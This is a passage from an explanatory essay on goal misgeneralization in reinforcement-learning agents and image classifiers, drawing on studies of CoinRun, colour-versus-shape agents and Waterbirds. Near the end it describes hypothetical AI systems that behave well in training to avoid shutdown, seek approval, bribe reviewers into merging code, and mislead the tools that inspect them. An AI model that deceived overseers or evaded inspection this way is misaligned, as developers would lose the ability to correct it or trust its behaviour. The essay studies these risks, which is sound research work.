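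To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and trained 100 new agents. When offered a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more strongly an agent preferred the green line to the red one, the more it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (*R*² = 0.56). The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came largely from an arbitrary choice between two colour channels.

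Training the same network on the same task did not give the same goal each time, though it should have if ease of representation alone decided the outcome. The third premise can still hold in a weaker form, in which training selects one of the easy goals and chance decides between goals that are about equally easy. The backgrounds give this version some support. Agents treated red and green lines differently in mazes with textured backgrounds, and the difference mostly disappeared when the backgrounds were black. The researchers suggest that the textures, which are unevenly distributed over the three color channels, made either the red or the green channel more useful than the other.

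The weaker premise is also less useful for prediction. "Colour or shape?" was the wrong question, though a natural one to ask. Nobody would have listed "bright in the red grid" among the candidate goals without looking at the separate channels. Also, 44% of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may still have learned something about shape.

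Rare exceptions make prediction even harder. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single large model can't tell from that one run whether it is typical. Pretraining might reduce this variation, since every fine-tuning run would start from the same representation, but the experiment can't show this because its agents weren't pretrained.

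### Causal confusion

Some researchers see goal misgeneralization as a result of causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described in 2019. Causal confusion occurs when a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the cause of an event for the cause itself. In CoinRun, touching the coin causes the reward, while reaching the wall only coincides with it. If reaching the wall is easier to learn, the agent adopts that as its goal instead.

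On this account, moving the coin works because the intervention changes only the supposed cause, as pasting a gull into a forest does. The account also points to an advantage agents have over classifiers, since agents can run their own experiments. Being able to experiment was little help in the original CoinRun levels, because the coin stood beside the wall and the level ended at the coin. The agent with the anti-expert could easily have tried a different sphere but did not.

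Causal confusion doesn't explain every case. Keys do cause chests to open, so the agent that hoarded them had identified a real cause but valued it beyond its use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent performing well across many changes to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The proof takes the agent's goal as given, so even an agent that understands this structure can pursue the wrong goal.

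### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

The fourth premise depends on that separation between knowledge and goal, and most of the evidence for it comes from agents. The CoinRun agent kept dodging enemies, and the red-expert agent kept finding its way around obstacles. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured this in three games, two about finding cheese in a maze and one with keys and chests. It scored the trained agents by the proxy goal on levels where the proxy and the true goal differ. The proxy had never served as a reward, but the agents kept enough skill on those levels to pursue it.

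Image classifiers meet part of the premise under Shah and colleagues' definition, by which a model is capable of a task if quick tuning brings the ability out. Refitting the last layer on Waterbirds brings out the ability to recognise the birds, so the network was capable of this even while its answers followed the background. Where refitting did not help, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with clothes and vehicles, the failure looks more like a missing capability.

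Agents do not always stay competent when the scene changes. In the colour-versus-shape study, some agents got lost when the line was blue, and those that preferred the red line to the green one did somewhat worse overall. Whether the change damages an agent's goal, its skill or both can depend on the random seed.

Almost any behaviour fits some goal if the observer chooses the goal afterwards. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the end of the level, for a tall wall or to the right. Langosco and colleagues addressed this problem by finding a case where these descriptions predict different behaviour. Only "move right" predicted that the agent would pass through a permeable wall. An attributed goal that predicts behaviour in a new test is more than a label, but the test doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to that goal.

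The combination matters because the usual remedies for poor generalization may backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that evaluates those outcomes. If the evaluation model is biased, improving the prediction model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

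### Where classifiers and agents differ

Shah and colleagues count image shortcuts as goal misgeneralization. They say that a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs had the goal "detect rulers", and that a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow had the goal "detect snow". Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, and think capability and goal are hard to separate in ordinary classification. They study agents partly because an agent's capability corresponds to its knowledge of the environment, and its goal to its knowledge of the reward.

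The caution seems right, because a classifier doesn't pursue anything. It gives one answer per picture and cannot make snow appear. An agent that runs to the right will jump over a new obstacle to keep going, and this persistence is the main reason to say it has a goal. On the broad definition, "goal" means little more than "the task that the outputs happen to solve", which makes the image cases true instances but tells us less about systems that plan.

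Classifiers and agents can both do worse than chance. A classifier that relies only on backgrounds does worse than a coin toss on images where the background conflicts with the label, and the agent behind the anti-expert scored below a random policy. But while a wrong label is a single error whose consequences depend on whoever uses it, an agent's errors can do further damage because each one changes its situation and can lead to a worse error.

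A label gives the right answer for an image whatever the network predicted, and the prediction doesn't change which images the network sees next. A reward only evaluates what the agent did, so the agent's behaviour also determines what it can learn from. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back after the agent had cut them all down.

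Image experiments also can't show whether training would produce a deceptive system. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with an undesired goal that behaves well in training because it knows that bad behaviour could lead its developers to shut it down. A system that does what its designers want would behave identically in training, so correct feedback could not tell the two apart. The first premise therefore applies to this pair as it does to birds and backgrounds. But bird classifiers give no reason to expect training to produce the deceptive system, which has to understand its own situation and plan around it. The evidence that networks rely on easy features might even make that outcome less likely, depending on how hard such planning is for the system in question.

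### When the intended concept is the easy one

The argument doesn't require the unintended goal to be easier. Its second premise says only that pretraining favours some goals, and better pretraining could favour the right one. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) develops this hope for human values. It starts from the observation that networks trained only to predict images often represent "tree" by a single neuron or direction. Wentworth suggests that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters to other things far away. The presence of a tree affects things beyond it, but the exact position of a leaf mostly doesn't. If so, systems that predict the world would tend to learn such concepts without being explicitly trained to.

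If human values are similar, a system with good enough pretraining might already represent them simply. Later training on rough feedback about what people want could then succeed by picking out that representation. Wentworth put the chance that a simple representation exists at about 70%, and the chance that later training would use it if it does at 10 to 20%. Wentworth's estimate for both happening was around 10%.

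Image results support the mechanism but not the odds. The ConvNeXt whose pretraining data included many bird species did well on Waterbirds with only a new last layer, and DINOv2 beat the other backbones on *Spawrious* with one labelled image per breed. The reduction in fine-tuning data that Li and colleagues reported is perhaps the closest equivalent for language models.

Wentworth distinguishes having a concept from pointing to it. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values but wouldn't give anyone a way to find them. Similarly, the features a backbone encodes can differ from those a classifier uses, and in image models the difference can be large.

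### What the rater approves

People who give feedback about values make mistakes and can be misled. A model trained on their labels could therefore learn "what the rater approves" instead of the intended concept, and approval fits every label because the labels record it. If raters approve a bad answer or reject a good one in 5% of cases, about 50 of 1,000 labels will match approval but not the intended concept. Conflicting examples taught the bird classifier to use the right feature, but these 50 would teach a model to use the wrong one, rater approval.

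One task built on Waterbirds, for example, wrongly lists some songbirds as seabirds. A network that can recognise species will fit those labels better by learning which species are on the seabird list than by learning which birds live near water.

Wentworth recognises this problem and concludes that the method would work only if the data were good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced them. Wentworth concedes that there may be no noise level that meets both conditions. Having few labels, which did so much harm with birds and backgrounds, might be an advantage here. With 40 labels and the same error rate, there are only about two disagreements, and a system could treat them as noise. As labels accumulate, mistakes that follow a pattern, such as approving whatever sounds confident, become worth learning, while purely random mistakes do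 not.

With few labels, then, the outcome depends on whether it is easier to learn what people will approve of or what they would want if they were better informed. Neither the image experiments nor the language-model studies measure this. There is some reason to fear that approval is easier, because internet text is full of ratings, praise and complaints, so a model that predicts text has had a lot of practice at predicting approval. Evidence of what people would want if they were better informed is less common and less direct.

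Shah and colleagues imagine how this could go wrong with a coding assistant. People train it by comparing the code changes it proposes and merging the good ones, and it learns the goal of getting them to click "merge". As long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, no one can tell that this isn't the intended goal. Later in the story, which they call implausible in its details, the system finds that bribing people works better.

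Asking for more labels separated birds from backgrounds, but it does not separate approval from the intended concept in the same way. Active learning, or a method that trains two disagreeing classifiers, could find cases where approval and the intended concept differ, but a rater would again label those cases by what they approve of. Separating the two requires a judgement that does not share the rater's mistakes, such as one from someone with more time or better information. Shah and colleagues suggest using other models to help people find flaws in a system's work, and examining the system's internal computations to check that it gives good answers for good reasons. They also note that a deceptive system might learn to mislead the tools that examine it.
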